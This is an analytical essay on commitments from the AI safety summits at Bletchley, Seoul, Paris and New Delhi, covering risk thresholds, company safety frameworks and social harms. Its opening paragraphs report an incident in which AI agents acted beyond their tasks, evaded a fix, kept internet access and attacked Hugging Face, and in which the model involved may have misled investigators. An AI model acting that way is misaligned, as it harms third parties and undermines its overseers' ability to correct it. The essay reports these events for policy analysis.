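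Replication matches the incident least well. OpenAI does not report that any model copied itself to an outside computer. The agents did adapt, rebuilding their message board by a different method after OpenAI wiped the old one. One agent nearing the end of its run also passed its notes to another with the same task and a larger budget, which then directed hundreds of others. The project continued after the agent that started it had stopped, without any copying of the model, and the phrase "replication and adaptation" does not really cover that.

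Whether the incident counts as loss of control depends on how long people must be unable to correct a system. OpenAI stopped the agents and took the main model out of use. But its first repair had failed within a day or so, and the agents had internet access from 8 July until an alert exposed them on 19 July. OpenAI says its current system for checking agents' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. The company calls the incident a "warning shot" and says future capabilities could allow "real loss of control". One of the outside investigators, writing in a personal capacity in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, also called it a major warning shot and thought it might be the last.

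Bletchley's softer phrase applies more clearly, because OpenAI described the agents' actions as unintended and misaligned with their assigned tasks, which is close to the signatories' wording. The attack on Hugging Face was a cyberattack, which the Seoul ministers did not include in their list of dangers, but paragraph 1.4 of their statement covers an agent that escapes its test environment to carry one out.

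The evidence is good by the standards of the subject, but it has gaps. The outside team spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates and could remove non-public information from the report. There was too much material to read by hand, so the team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the team. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it belonged to a wider pattern. METR wants independent researchers to examine such causes after serious incidents, including whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full inquiry could take weeks or months.

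## Seoul's promise of thresholds for severe risk

The ministers in Seoul did not decide how much help with weapons or evasion of oversight would be too much, but they planned to set thresholds for both. A threshold is a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which a model's risk counts as severe unless somebody reduces it. Fixing the level early matters because a company that has finished a model and has a rival close behind has strong reasons to decide that a worrying test result is acceptable.

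To set a threshold, a developer or regulator has to choose a capability, find a test for it, and decide which result crosses the threshold and what happens then. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an "if-then" relationship between two measurements. If a measure of danger reaches a set level, a measure of the safeguards must reach a set level too. A developer that cannot bring its safeguards to that level should stop developing or releasing the model.

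The test also has to bring out everything the model can do, because a weak test would make any model look safe. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists this as a feature that companies' policies share.

### An example with invented numbers

Here is how a threshold for biological weapons might work. All the numbers are invented.

A developer recruits 200 volunteers with no laboratory training and gives them a harmless task that requires some of the skills needed to make a weapon. Half may use only the internet, while the other half may also use the model with its safeguards switched off. The developer has announced beforehand that the model crosses the threshold if it raises the success rate by at least 15 percentage points, and that the developer will not release such a model until safeguards bring the increase below 3 points.

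Five of the 100 volunteers without the model succeed, compared with 24 of the 100 with it. This 19-point increase crosses the 15-point threshold, but with groups this small the margin of error is about 9 points either way, so the true increase could be anywhere from about 10 to 28 points. The developer should therefore have decided in advance whether to compare the threshold with the measured increase or with one end of the range. A cautious developer would use the top of the range, and would sometimes have to act on a model whose measured increase was well under 15 points.

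The developer then adds safeguards and repeats the trial. This time 7 of the 100 volunteers with the model succeed, against 5 of the 100 without it. The measured increase of 2 points is below the threshold of 3, but the margin of error is about 7 points, so the trial cannot show that the true increase is below 3. That would take several thousand volunteers in each group, which helps explain why companies prefer to write their thresholds in words.

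### Capability, risk and computing power

The 15-point line is a capability threshold because it concerns what people can do with the model. A risk threshold concerns the harm that would follow, and developers would normally express it as a probability and a severity.

Suppose (with more invented numbers) that the developer will accept at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that its model leads to an attack killing a thousand people. It has to guess how many people would try, say ten a year, and how often someone whom the model has helped through the laboratory stage would succeed at everything else. If that success rate is 1 in 1,000, the yearly risk is 10 × 0.19 × 0.001, roughly 1 in 500, which is far over the limit. If it is 1 in 100,000, the risk is roughly 1 in 50,000 and the model passes. A threshold of risk is closer to what people care about, but whether the model passes here depends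 on a success rate that no test of the model can measure.

A threshold based on computing power is much easier to apply. It is set as a number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which a developer knows before training starts, while what the model can do may become clear only afterwards. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) gives this as the reason governments use computing power as a proxy for capability and risk, and describes 10²⁶ operations as an emerging standard for extra scrutiny.

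Computing power is a sensible way to choose which models to test but a poor way to decide which ones are dangerous. By Belfield's figures, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of that standard, so it would have escaped scrutiny, even though people at Bletchley already thought that models like it made misuse slightly easier. Better training methods would make the problem worse by getting the same capability from less computing.

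### What the ministers promised

In paragraph 1.2 of their statement, the ministers acknowledged a role in "identifying thresholds" at which the risks from frontier AI would be severe without appropriate mitigations. They suggested judging those risks by a model's capabilities, propensities, safeguards, foreseeable misuses, setting of use and reach. This would allow thresholds based on either capability or risk. The ministers did not list computing power, but they left room for "other relevant risk factors".

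The deadline is in paragraph W3, near the end. The ministers said there that they planned to work with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds and define the capabilities that could pose severe risks, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" ahead of the summit in France.

Read strictly, that phrase commits the ministers only to make an attempt. They can fail to achieve an ambition without breaking a promise, and governments that receive a proposal "for consideration" are free to reject it. The ministers also named no lead country or drafting group and set no date for a first version.

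The UK government, which co-hosted the summit, described a firmer commitment than the ministers' statement did. It announced that countries had agreed to develop "shared risk thresholds", a phrase absent from that statement, and mentioned the ambition of developing proposals only in the next paragraph. Computer Weekly reported that the countries would be "collectively agreeing on risk thresholds". MLex, a news service that covers regulation, used an equally firm title, *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024), but reported more accurately in the summary that ministers had agreed to "collaborate on establishing" the thresholds.

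Twenty-seven countries and the EU had committed themselves only to trying to write down common limits, although someone who relied on the announcement would think they had committed to the limits themselves. This difference matters for judging what happened next.

### The companies' parallel promise

The companies had promised more the day before, 21 May 2024, when sixteen of them agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, according to the UK Government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Zhipu AI from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. More organisations joined later, and the UK Government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records an addition to the list on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit.

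The companies promised to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the summit in France (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024, in AGORA, a database of AI policy documents). Each framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable".

In practice, each company decides when a risk is intolerable, although the passive wording leaves this unstated. The signatories did not agree on a common definition of intolerable risk. Each company was to explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which its models would pose such a risk. It was also to take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". The signatories accepted that thresholds could be based on capabilities, estimates of risk, safeguards or the setting in which people use a model,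 but said it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed one.

Unlike the ministers, the companies also promised that, "in the extreme", they would not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risks below their thresholds.

So the governments and the companies were setting different thresholds. Michelle Donelan, then the British technology secretary, said companies would set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models", while countries would set thresholds "where risks become severe". In the invented example, the 15-point increase without safeguards is the kind of threshold the ministers wanted, and the 3-point increase with safeguards is the kind the companies promised. A model can cross the governments' threshold and still be fit for release if its safeguards are good enough.

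Some companies had such frameworks before the Seoul summit. METR's *Published company policies* dates the first version of Anthropic's to September 2023, before the Bletchley summit, and OpenAI also adopted one that year. Some of what looks like compliance would therefore have happened anyway.

### What later reviews found

METR keeps a list of who has published what. Combining the names in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* gives this picture:

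| What the company published | Companies |
|---|---|
| A framework for severe risks | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI |
| Something narrower | IBM (a summary of existing practices), Samsung (a framework for AI that runs on its devices) |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

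That makes twelve of the twenty signatories. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) counts eight that failed to publish, which matches METR's list if IBM and Samsung count as failures. The eight include all three Chinese signatories.

The number of published frameworks stopped growing soon after the deadline. An earlier copy of METR's list had eleven, including a draft from xAI. Nvidia then published the twelfth, and Stelling and colleagues still found twelve in December 2025. In its July *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, still urged Mistral to publish a full framework and reported that Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had none.

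Publishing a framework is also easier than keeping the rest of the promise. The Midas Project (2025), a group that monitors AI companies, reported a week after the Paris summit that most of the original sixteen companies had failed to meet at least one part of it. The group counted Meta among them, although Meta had published a framework.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management, graded the twelve frameworks in more detail, using 65 weighted criteria they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices of its peers would have scored 54%.

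The companies' low scores on thresholds are hard to excuse, because thresholds were the centre of the promise. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition, so an outsider could not tell whether a model had crossed the line, although the signatories had said outsiders should be able to. The low totals are less damning than they look, because SaferAI chose the standard, one of the paper's authors had helped to devise it, and young industries seldom have mature procedures. The grades also cover what companies wrote rather than what they did.

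Even a precise threshold has little effect if a company has no plan for what to do when a model crosses it. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no procedure connecting its thresholds to decisions about releasing a model, though the signatories had promised "explicit processes" for when a threshold was crossed. It was unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of the executives.

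Outsiders also struggle to find out whether a company follows its own framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) proposes independent checks for this reason, and notes that Anthropic and G42 had committed to commissioning them.

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as danger approaches, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The third major version of Anthropic's safety policy, from February 2026, turned some binding commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not commit to following alone.

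Whether this breaks the Seoul commitments is debatable. The signatories reserved the right to change their "approaches" if they explained the changes in public, and Anthropic published its new policy. However, they reserved that right because the science was still developing. Learning more about biology tests gives a company a reason to change them, but a competitor's behaviour is not scientific evidence of how dangerous a model is. The promise not to deploy a model with intolerable risks also contained no exception for what competitors do.

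The institute's grades come from a panel of seven experts who had to rely mainly on public information. Another panel might well have given different grades. The weaker pledges are easier to verify because they are in the companies' own documents.

### What became of the governments' promise

The governments did worse than the companies at keeping the Seoul promise. The Paris statement sets no thresholds and defines no dangerous capabilities. Its signatories only noted the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits.

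The leaders in Seoul had also "noted" the companies' commitments on the day they were made, so the same verb in Paris was probably not a snub. By Paris, however, the governments' own half of the work on thresholds had disappeared.

No joint proposal on thresholds from the Seoul signatories, or draft of one, appears to be public, so it is unclear whether anyone wrote one or who would have. Officials may have exchanged papers in private or left the question to another international body. The text that EU member states approved before the Paris summit opened already lacked thresholds.

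One plausible explanation is that nobody was responsible for setting the thresholds. The ministers gave the AI safety institutes some work, such as sharing evaluation datasets and collaborating on guidelines for testing. But a guideline for running a test does not establish which results are too dangerous, and a technical institute would need political instructions to decide that. In a paper written four months after Seoul, Belfield still placed the development of safeguards through the summits in a later phase of his proposed scheme.

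The politics had also changed. Britain and the United States had new governments, and France wanted a summit about opportunity. None of this shows that a government vetoed the thresholds. France and India, which hosted the later summits, had both signed the ministers' statement, so they let a plan they had endorsed lapse.

### Who should set the line?

Perhaps governments were right to leave thresholds to developers and national law. Developers know their models best and can revise a test as soon as it proves too easy. METR lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, whereas the summits took place about once a year and dozens of governments had to agree on each sentence. A numerical threshold that they all accepted in 2024 might have been useless by 2026.

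Unlike legislators, a summit also cannot enforce anything. Stelling and colleagues explain that companies can show they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give regulators a framework that meets set criteria. California requires large developers to publish frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, had said in 2024 that the commitments would help lay the foundation for domestic regulation.

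These are good arguments against having ministers write test protocols, but much weaker ones for letting each company decide how much danger the public should accept. A developer is an expert on how often its model helps a novice in the laboratory, but it has no special authority to decide whether a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of mass murder is tolerable, particularly when most of the possible victims live in other countries.

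National law only partly solves this. Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less, and it is still unclear what would count as a violation under California law. Other countries have been slower. The British government elected in 2024 promised to legislate on frontier AI but had not done so when *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reviewed its record.

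A government can also step in without a threshold. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its public release, citing national security. Such an order shows that a state can act quickly, but it comes after the release, and the next developer cannot learn from it which test result would lead to another order.

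Voluntary promises tend to work best on the companies that need them least. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) graded sixteen companies on an earlier set of promises to the US government. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74.4%, and the other ten averaged 40.7%. Those promises differed from Seoul's, but the gap is especially worrying for severe risks because an attacker needs only one dangerous model and will presumably choose the one with the weakest safeguards.

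Several people who welcomed the companies' commitments in 2024 wanted governments to go further. Yoshua Bengio, who led the international scientific report on AI safety, said regulation would obviously have to accompany the commitments. Beth Barnes of METR called international agreement on "red lines" vital. Yi Zeng, a Chinese researcher, wanted thresholds to be interoperable, so that a result considered dangerous in one country would also be considered dangerous in another.

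Governments could have set a threshold without choosing a number. They might have agreed, for instance, that no company should release a model that meaningfully helps novices make biological weapons until an outside body has tested its safeguards, and let regulators set and update the details. This would have gone slightly beyond what they had already signed.

The companies' recent statements strengthen the case for a shared threshold. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive has said he would support a pause. Their support depends on well-resourced rivals in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. None of them has defined what would trigger such a pause. A shared threshold could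 supply the trigger, but no company or national regulator can set one alone.

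## Disinformation, jobs, energy and unequal access

By Paris the thresholds had disappeared, but one concern from Bletchley remained under a new name. In the text that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, the signatories promised to "keep addressing the risks of AI to information integrity", the only time they used the word "risks". Most of their statement deals with subjects that had been minor or missing at Bletchley, such as jobs, electricity and the dominance of a few companies.

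The table gives a few words from each summit and shows whether the signatories treated the subject as a harm to prevent or a benefit to spread.

| Subject | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False or unreliable information | Harm: "risks such as disinformation" | Absent | Harm: "risks of AI to information integrity" | Absent |
| Unequal access | Benefit: "bridging the digital divide" | Benefit: "shared equitably" | Both: "narrow the inequalities" | Benefit: "access to AI resources" |
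| Work | Harm, without details: "employment" | Benefit: "upskilled and reskilled" | Mostly benefit: "positively shapes the future of work" | Benefit: "skilling and reskilling" |
| AI's energy use | Absent | Harm: "potential environmental footprint" | Both: "sustainable AI systems" | Harm: "growing demands of AI on energy" |
| Market concentration | Absent | Absent | Harm: "avoiding market concentration" | Absent |

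### From disinformation to information integrity

The Bletchley signatories worried that frontier AI "may amplify" disinformation, which was enough for the third grade of emphasis. Earlier in the same text, in a passage on AI in daily life, they also noted "unforeseen risks" from the ability to manipulate content or generate deceptive content. Deceptive content is a broader category than disinformation, because it includes things like the cloned voice a thief uses to ask a grandmother for money. People were already faking voices and photographs with AI in 2023, so "unforeseen" was an odd word for these risks.

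None of the three Seoul texts names disinformation. The ministers wrote of "manipulation and deception", but only as ways for an AI system to evade human oversight. The leaders wanted to "protect and promote democratic values", according to the text from the Australian government, but did not say what threatened those values. Perhaps the ministers left disinformation out because it suited thresholds badly. Almost any chatbot in 2024 could write a convincing false news story, so a threshold for meaningful help with disinformation would have applied to nearly every model on the market. But this is a guess, and the ministers could have named the danger without proposing a threshold for it.

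Disinformation is false information that someone spreads to deceive people. Information integrity is the reliability of the information people receive. It can get worse without any disinformation, for example when a chatbot with old data gives voters the wrong polling date. Disinformation can also do almost no damage to information integrity, as when only three people hear a forged recording of a candidate and none of them believes it.

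The difference between fighting disinformation and protecting information integrity matters to governments that disagree about controlling speech. A government that promises to fight disinformation has to decide which statements are false and who meant to deceive, and the obvious next step is to silence or punish the speaker. The US constitution protects most false statements. China makes it a crime to spread certain false reports online, such as invented disasters. The EU requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to public debate and elections. All three could promise to protect information integrity without changing their own rules on speech.

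The Paris wording is so flexible that it is not much use for judging what a signatory later does. If an official deleted reports of a factory accident because nobody had verified them, the official could claim to have protected the integrity of information, while the journalists who wrote the reports could reply that the official had destroyed it. The wording does not settle which of them is right.

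None of this proves that the drafters chose the phrase to hide a disagreement. They may have borrowed it from the UN's Global Digital Compact, which they cite and which has a passage on information integrity. Agreement on the older word was also possible, since China and the United States had both accepted "disinformation" at Bletchley. The United States did not sign in Paris even with the softer phrase.

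The Paris wording is better in one respect, because it covers AI in general, whereas the special concern at Bletchley was about frontier AI. A cheap image generator that is several years old can still flood an election campaign with forged photographs, and the Bletchley sentence does not really cover it.

The Paris signatories named information integrity but expressed no particular alarm about it, so it gets only the second grade. The New Delhi text, as published by the Embassy of India, Belgrade, does not mention it. The closest passage is about "increasing AI literacy", which might help people recognise a fake, but the signatories presented it as a way to realise "the full promise of AI".

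### Unequal access

Inclusion was a theme of the summits before Paris, where the signatories put the word "inclusive" in the title of their statement. The Bletchley signatories used the word six times in a somewhat longer text, compared with five times in Paris including the title. They also mentioned the digital divide, the gap between people who have good access to digital technology and people who lack it, and they wanted to help developing countries build their own AI capacity. In Seoul, leaders made inclusivity one of three goals, alongside safety and innovation, and ministers gave it a section of its own.

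The Seoul signatories also began to refer to "AI and digital divides". A country can have fast internet and still lack the computing power, data and trained engineers to build AI systems, so the new phrase covers countries that "digital divides" alone might have missed.

The order of priorities changed in Paris. Reducing digital divides came first in a list of six, and the signatories wrote of the "need and urgency to narrow the inequalities". Because they used the word "urgency", inequality reaches the third grade there, above information integrity.

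The New Delhi signatories gave access more space than any signatories before them. They wrote about affordable connectivity, cheaper AI resources and spreading successful uses from one region to another. They did not use the words "divide" or "inclusive", and they described what people without AI should receive but not the gap between those people and everyone else.

Unequal access to AI is a risk, rather than just a benefit that some people have yet to receive, if those without access end up worse off. Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*, gives the example of a farmer in rural India who photographs a dying plant and wants to look it up, but does not speak English. If AI cannot help her, she may be no worse off than she was ten years ago. But AI would harm her, even if she never used it, if larger farms used it to raise their yields and the price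 of her crop fell, or if her bank started to judge loans with a system that misreads her language. The Bletchley signatories treated AI as a remedy for the development gap, and a hint that it might also be a cause appears only in Paris.

### Work, energy and market concentration

The Bletchley Declaration lists "employment" among the areas where people already use AI. Its signatories saw significant risks in all those areas, but the context suggests they were thinking of unfair hiring software at least as much as lost jobs. The Seoul ministers wanted workers to become "confident users and developers of AI". The Paris signatories hoped for AI deployment that "positively shapes" labour markets, but admitted they needed to know more about AI's effects. The New Delhi signatories were preparing people for "a future AI driven economy" with voluntary principles for retraining and a playbook on workforce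 development.

No summit text mentions people losing their jobs to AI. The texts' emphasis on training implies that workers will be fine if they adapt. That may be true for an accountant who learns to supervise a bookkeeping program, but it is less obviously true if the firm then needs two accountants instead of ten, because training helps decide who keeps those two jobs and doesn't restore the other eight.

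Energy is the only subject on which the description of harm became clearer. The Bletchley signatories mentioned clean energy only as something AI could help with. Six months later, the Seoul ministers encouraged developers to consider their "energy and resource consumption" and to use low-power chips. The Paris signatories nevertheless claimed to have discussed AI and energy "at a Summit for the first time". That may be true of the discussion, which included companies and civil society, but governments had already endorsed a text in Seoul that addressed energy use.

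The New Delhi signatories then recognised AI's "growing demands" on energy, infrastructure and natural resources. This is the plainest admission of a drawback in their declaration. Their answer was efficiency, which reduces total consumption only if use grows slowly enough. If engineers halve the electricity used per request and people then make three times as many requests, total consumption rises by half. The same passage is about "resilient" infrastructure and cheaper systems, so the signatories may have been worried less about the environment than about having enough power to run the data centres.

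Only the Paris signatories mentioned market concentration, in which a few companies control most of a market. They listed "avoiding market concentration" among the ways to make innovation thrive. The Seoul ministers had come fairly close when they promised to help small firms, start-ups and universities get access to AI resources, but they did not mention the companies that already had those resources. The New Delhi signatories wrote of "democratizing" AI resources, also without mentioning those companies. Everyone could get cheap access to a model that one company owns without the market becoming any less concentrated.

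The Paris phrase also reflected industrial interests. A government can sincerely dislike market concentration and also want its own companies to have a larger share. In a press release from the summit, Current AI (2025), a new funding body, quoted President Emmanuel Macron as saying that the body would contribute to "diversifying the market" and to developing AI ecosystems in France and Europe.

### What became of the Paris bodies

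The Paris signatories announced new bodies for several of these subjects. The largest was a "Public Interest AI Platform and Incubator", meant to support and connect existing projects and reduce digital divides. Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists the platform's nine founding countries as Chile, Finland, France, Germany, India, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and Slovenia.

The statement does not name the organisation that would run the platform, but it is very probably Current AI, which launched at the same summit with much the same purpose. Fortune's *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation* (2025) reported that nine countries supported Current AI, including France, Chile, Finland, Germany, Kenya and Nigeria. These supporters do not exactly match the platform's founders, since Fortune also names Switzerland, which is not a founder.

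Current AI funds work to give people access to useful local datasets, for instance in healthcare, to promote tools that anyone can adapt, and to make AI accountable through audits and public oversight. The MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI* describes the aim as "to prevent the harms and harness the benefits of AI", which is more balanced than most of the summit's language.

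Current AI was slow to start. It announced an interim committee in May 2025 and was still looking for its first chief executive in mid-July (Current AI, 2025). It later hired Ayah Bdeir, who had run AI strategy at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser. It had launched with about $400 million, and seventeen months later the total had barely grown. According to Stanciuc, by July 2026 it had commitments of just over $400 million, including €100 million from France, and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years.

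Stanciuc reports that Current AI's first grants gave $3.2 million to four organisations, less than 1% of the money committed. New foundations often start slowly, and it makes some sense to hire people who can judge applications before handing out hundreds of millions of dollars. Still, grants on this scale will not noticeably change the market for AI models. Two of the funders, Google DeepMind and Salesforce, are part of the industry that Current AI wants to offer an alternative to. Bdeir says that the backers are "funders" rather than investors, so they expect no financial return, but they could still have views about which projects deserve support.

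Its most concrete result so far is in India, where Current AI has worked on a handheld device that runs offline in 22 Indian languages and would suit Stanciuc's farmer. The Tribune's *Digital India BHASHINI Division, Current AI and Kalpa Impact launch VYOMA* (2026) reports that developers unveiled the device, Sunno Sutra, at the New Delhi summit. In June 2026 Current AI and the Indian government's language-technology division opened a competition to build voice programs for it, covering farming, health, education and public services. Sunno Sutra is a reference device, a design for developers to build on, so its existence does not show that many farmers have used one. The project also addresses access far more than accountability, which is the part of Current AI's work closest to preventing harm.

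The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy impact with the International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy. The agency opened it in April 2025 and projected in an accompanying report that data centres would use more than twice as much electricity in 2030 as in 2024. Without these figures, governments would have to rely largely on what companies choose to disclose, but the observatory cannot make anyone use less power.

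For jobs, the signatories proposed a network of observatories. The Australian Government (2025), which joined, describes it as a "voluntary platform for knowledge exchange, capacity-building, and dialogue". Comparing countries is a sensible way to study the problem. If vacancies for junior translators fall in one country, a local recession could be the cause, but if they fall in ten countries with very different economies, AI becomes a more likely explanation. However, the network depends on its members collecting comparable figures, and the Paris statement does not require them to collect any or to act on what they learn.

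The New Delhi signatories did not mention any of these bodies. They took note of or recognised nine other charters, platforms, sets of principles and playbooks, none of them binding. Current AI was present in New Delhi, so the omission does not mean the Paris bodies had failed. But each host has an incentive to launch something of its own, and nobody is responsible for reporting on what the previous host launched.

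### Neglected risks or competing goals

One interpretation is that the Bletchley summit undervalued ordinary harms and later summits corrected the mistake. The Bletchley Declaration gives this some support. It called fairness, bias, privacy and similar issues "critically important", but mostly welcomed other forums' work on them and kept its own agenda for frontier AI. The Paris passages on inequality, information integrity and market concentration look like corrections, as does the New Delhi passage on energy.

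People outside the negotiations made the case more forcefully. In remarks published by the United Nations, Secretary-General António Guterres said that the power of AI "sits in the hands of a few" and that this concentration could deepen geopolitical divides. He was describing unequal access as a danger that AI creates. The Paris organisers had heard a similar concern when they consulted 800 companies and civil society groups. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, respondents did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI and wanted a say in its design and governance.

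The less flattering interpretation is that goals displaced risks. The Paris signatories wanted AI to deliver "opportunity for sustainable growth", and those in New Delhi looked forward to "a prosperous future for humanity". In the same press kit, the organisers promised "a shift from science fiction to reality". "Science fiction" is a common way to dismiss warnings about catastrophe, though the organisers may only have meant that the public has strange ideas about robots. They also promised a week of demonstrations of AI's uses, which is an unlikely setting for discussing such warnings.

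The Seoul ministers' statement is evidence that social and economic subjects could be added without displacing the catastrophic risks. It covers chemical weapons, evasion of human oversight, low-power chips and digital literacy in a few pages, and 27 countries and the EU endorsed all of it.

Energy was the only one of these subjects whose harms governments came to describe more exactly, as they had with biological weapons between Bletchley and Seoul. If they had come to see the others as neglected risks, those descriptions should have become more exact too. Instead, information integrity and market concentration appeared in the Paris text and were gone a year later, and job losses never appeared. The idea that governments were correcting earlier neglect therefore explains a fair amount of the Paris text but very little of the New Delhi text, which gives no more recognition to forged recordings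 that might mislead voters than to engineered viruses.

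## Why Bletchley began with catastrophe and Seoul both narrowed and widened the agenda

British officials described the ordinary harms of AI at some length before the Bletchley summit, but chose to leave them to other forums. Their choice followed a change in the government's emphasis during the spring of 2023.

In March of that year Rishi Sunak's government published a white paper that prioritised growth over emerging risks and called it "premature" to regulate the models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It then put £100 million into a taskforce meant to give Britain its own AI capabilities. By the summer, as Ritchie and colleagues recount, Sunak had announced a global summit on AI safety and turned the taskforce towards safety. Its new head, the entrepreneur Ian Hogarth, had signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models.

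In May the heads of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI had met Sunak, discussed how severe the existential risk from AI might be, and argued that Britain could lead an international summit. That month all three also signed a public statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

Sunak quoted that statement a week before the summit, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). He placed losing control of AI among the "most unlikely but extreme cases" and admitted that some experts believed it would never happen. But he argued that leaders had a duty to act because the consequences would be very serious and the developers themselves were warning of them.

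This argument depends more on how bad a catastrophe would be than on how likely it is. People insure their houses without expecting a fire, which makes sense if the premium is small compared with the possible loss. Sunak proposed precautions that would cost little: a testing institute, a joint statement on the nature of the risks and an expert panel inspired by the UN's climate panel. He said Britain would not "rush to regulate", and he expected safe AI to bring jobs and investment. Focusing on frontier risk therefore suited a government that wanted to lead the world on AI without passing many laws about it.

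### What the British left out

Officials announced the scope in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), an introduction for people following the event. They would concentrate on misuse and loss of control. Misinformation, bias and mass automation were, in their view, "best addressed by the existing international processes", such as those at the OECD and the Council of Europe. Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, gave the same pair of priorities in *What does the future of AI look like?*

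The UK government's own discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, was broader and covers societal harms before misuse and loss of control. It discusses biased decisions in hiring and lending, job disruption, the spread of false information and the market power of a few developers. Eight outside experts commented on the draft, including Paul Christiano, who works on keeping AI systems aligned with human intent, and Arvind Narayanan, a prominent sceptic of claims about AI.

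The paper is also franker about the uncertainty than most politicians' statements. It describes catastrophic loss of control as "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk". On weapons, it notes that studies had not yet compared AI systems with ordinary web search, so nobody knew how much more the systems helped. The case for putting these risks first therefore rested on how bad they could be and on the view that other bodies were already dealing with the other risks.

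Some critics argued, less charitably, that AI companies had steered the government towards distant dangers to protect their current products. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Safety Summit Faces Criticisms for Narrow Focus* quotes Andrew Strait of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, who called "frontier model" a "moving-target term that excludes the existing models" from governance. He was right about the definition used by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, which covered only models that "exceed" the most advanced existing ones and so left out everything already on sale. The British definition said "match or exceed", so it included GPT-4.

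The companies had access, and the meeting in May probably helped to put the risk of extinction on the prime minister's agenda. But scientists with no product to protect had issued the same warnings, and a House of Lords committee had suggested a global AI summit in London in 2018. The companies also agreed at Bletchley to let outsiders test their next models, which seems at odds with a campaign to avoid scrutiny, though the testing was voluntary.

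### The leaked draft and the invitation to China

A draft declaration dated 16 October, seen by Bloomberg and described in its report in The Japan Times (2023), shows how far Britain got the wording it wanted. Sunak wanted other countries to accept the phrase "catastrophic harm", and they did. However, the draft traced that harm to the "most dangerous capabilities" of AI models, while the final text referred to their "most significant capabilities".

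The wording on control changed more. According to The National's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit set to highlight risk of catastrophic harm* (2023), the draft said that AI systems could "seek to increase their own influence" and "reduce human control". The British discussion paper used nearly the same words, but attributed the idea to "some experts" and added that others contested it. The signatories agreed to the much milder "issues of control". Nobody has said publicly who wanted the change. It may even have been the British, since their own paper treated the claim as disputed.

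China is an obvious possible explanation for Bletchley's agenda, because its invitation was the most contentious. Some Conservatives opposed it, while Sunak's team thought an agreement without China would mean far less, according to Ritchie and colleagues. In his speech, Sunak said there could be "no serious strategy" for AI that did not at least try to engage all the leading AI powers.

Inviting China may have made catastrophe a more attractive subject. Rival governments can agree that terrorists should not have biological weapons even if they agree on nothing else, whereas a summit on surveillance or free speech would have started with an argument. But China's presence explains the emphasis on catastrophe better than it explains what was left out, since China signed a declaration that mentions human rights and privacy.

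### The complaints about scope

More than 100 organisations and individuals complained to Sunak in an open letter on 30 October 2023. As Cantwell-Corn reported in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023), the signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and trade union confederations representing tens of millions of workers. They thought the summit was "overly focused on speculation" about remote risks from systems whose makers now wanted to shape the rules. They worried about people losing jobs or loans because of an algorithm, and about small firms being unable to compete with big technology companies.

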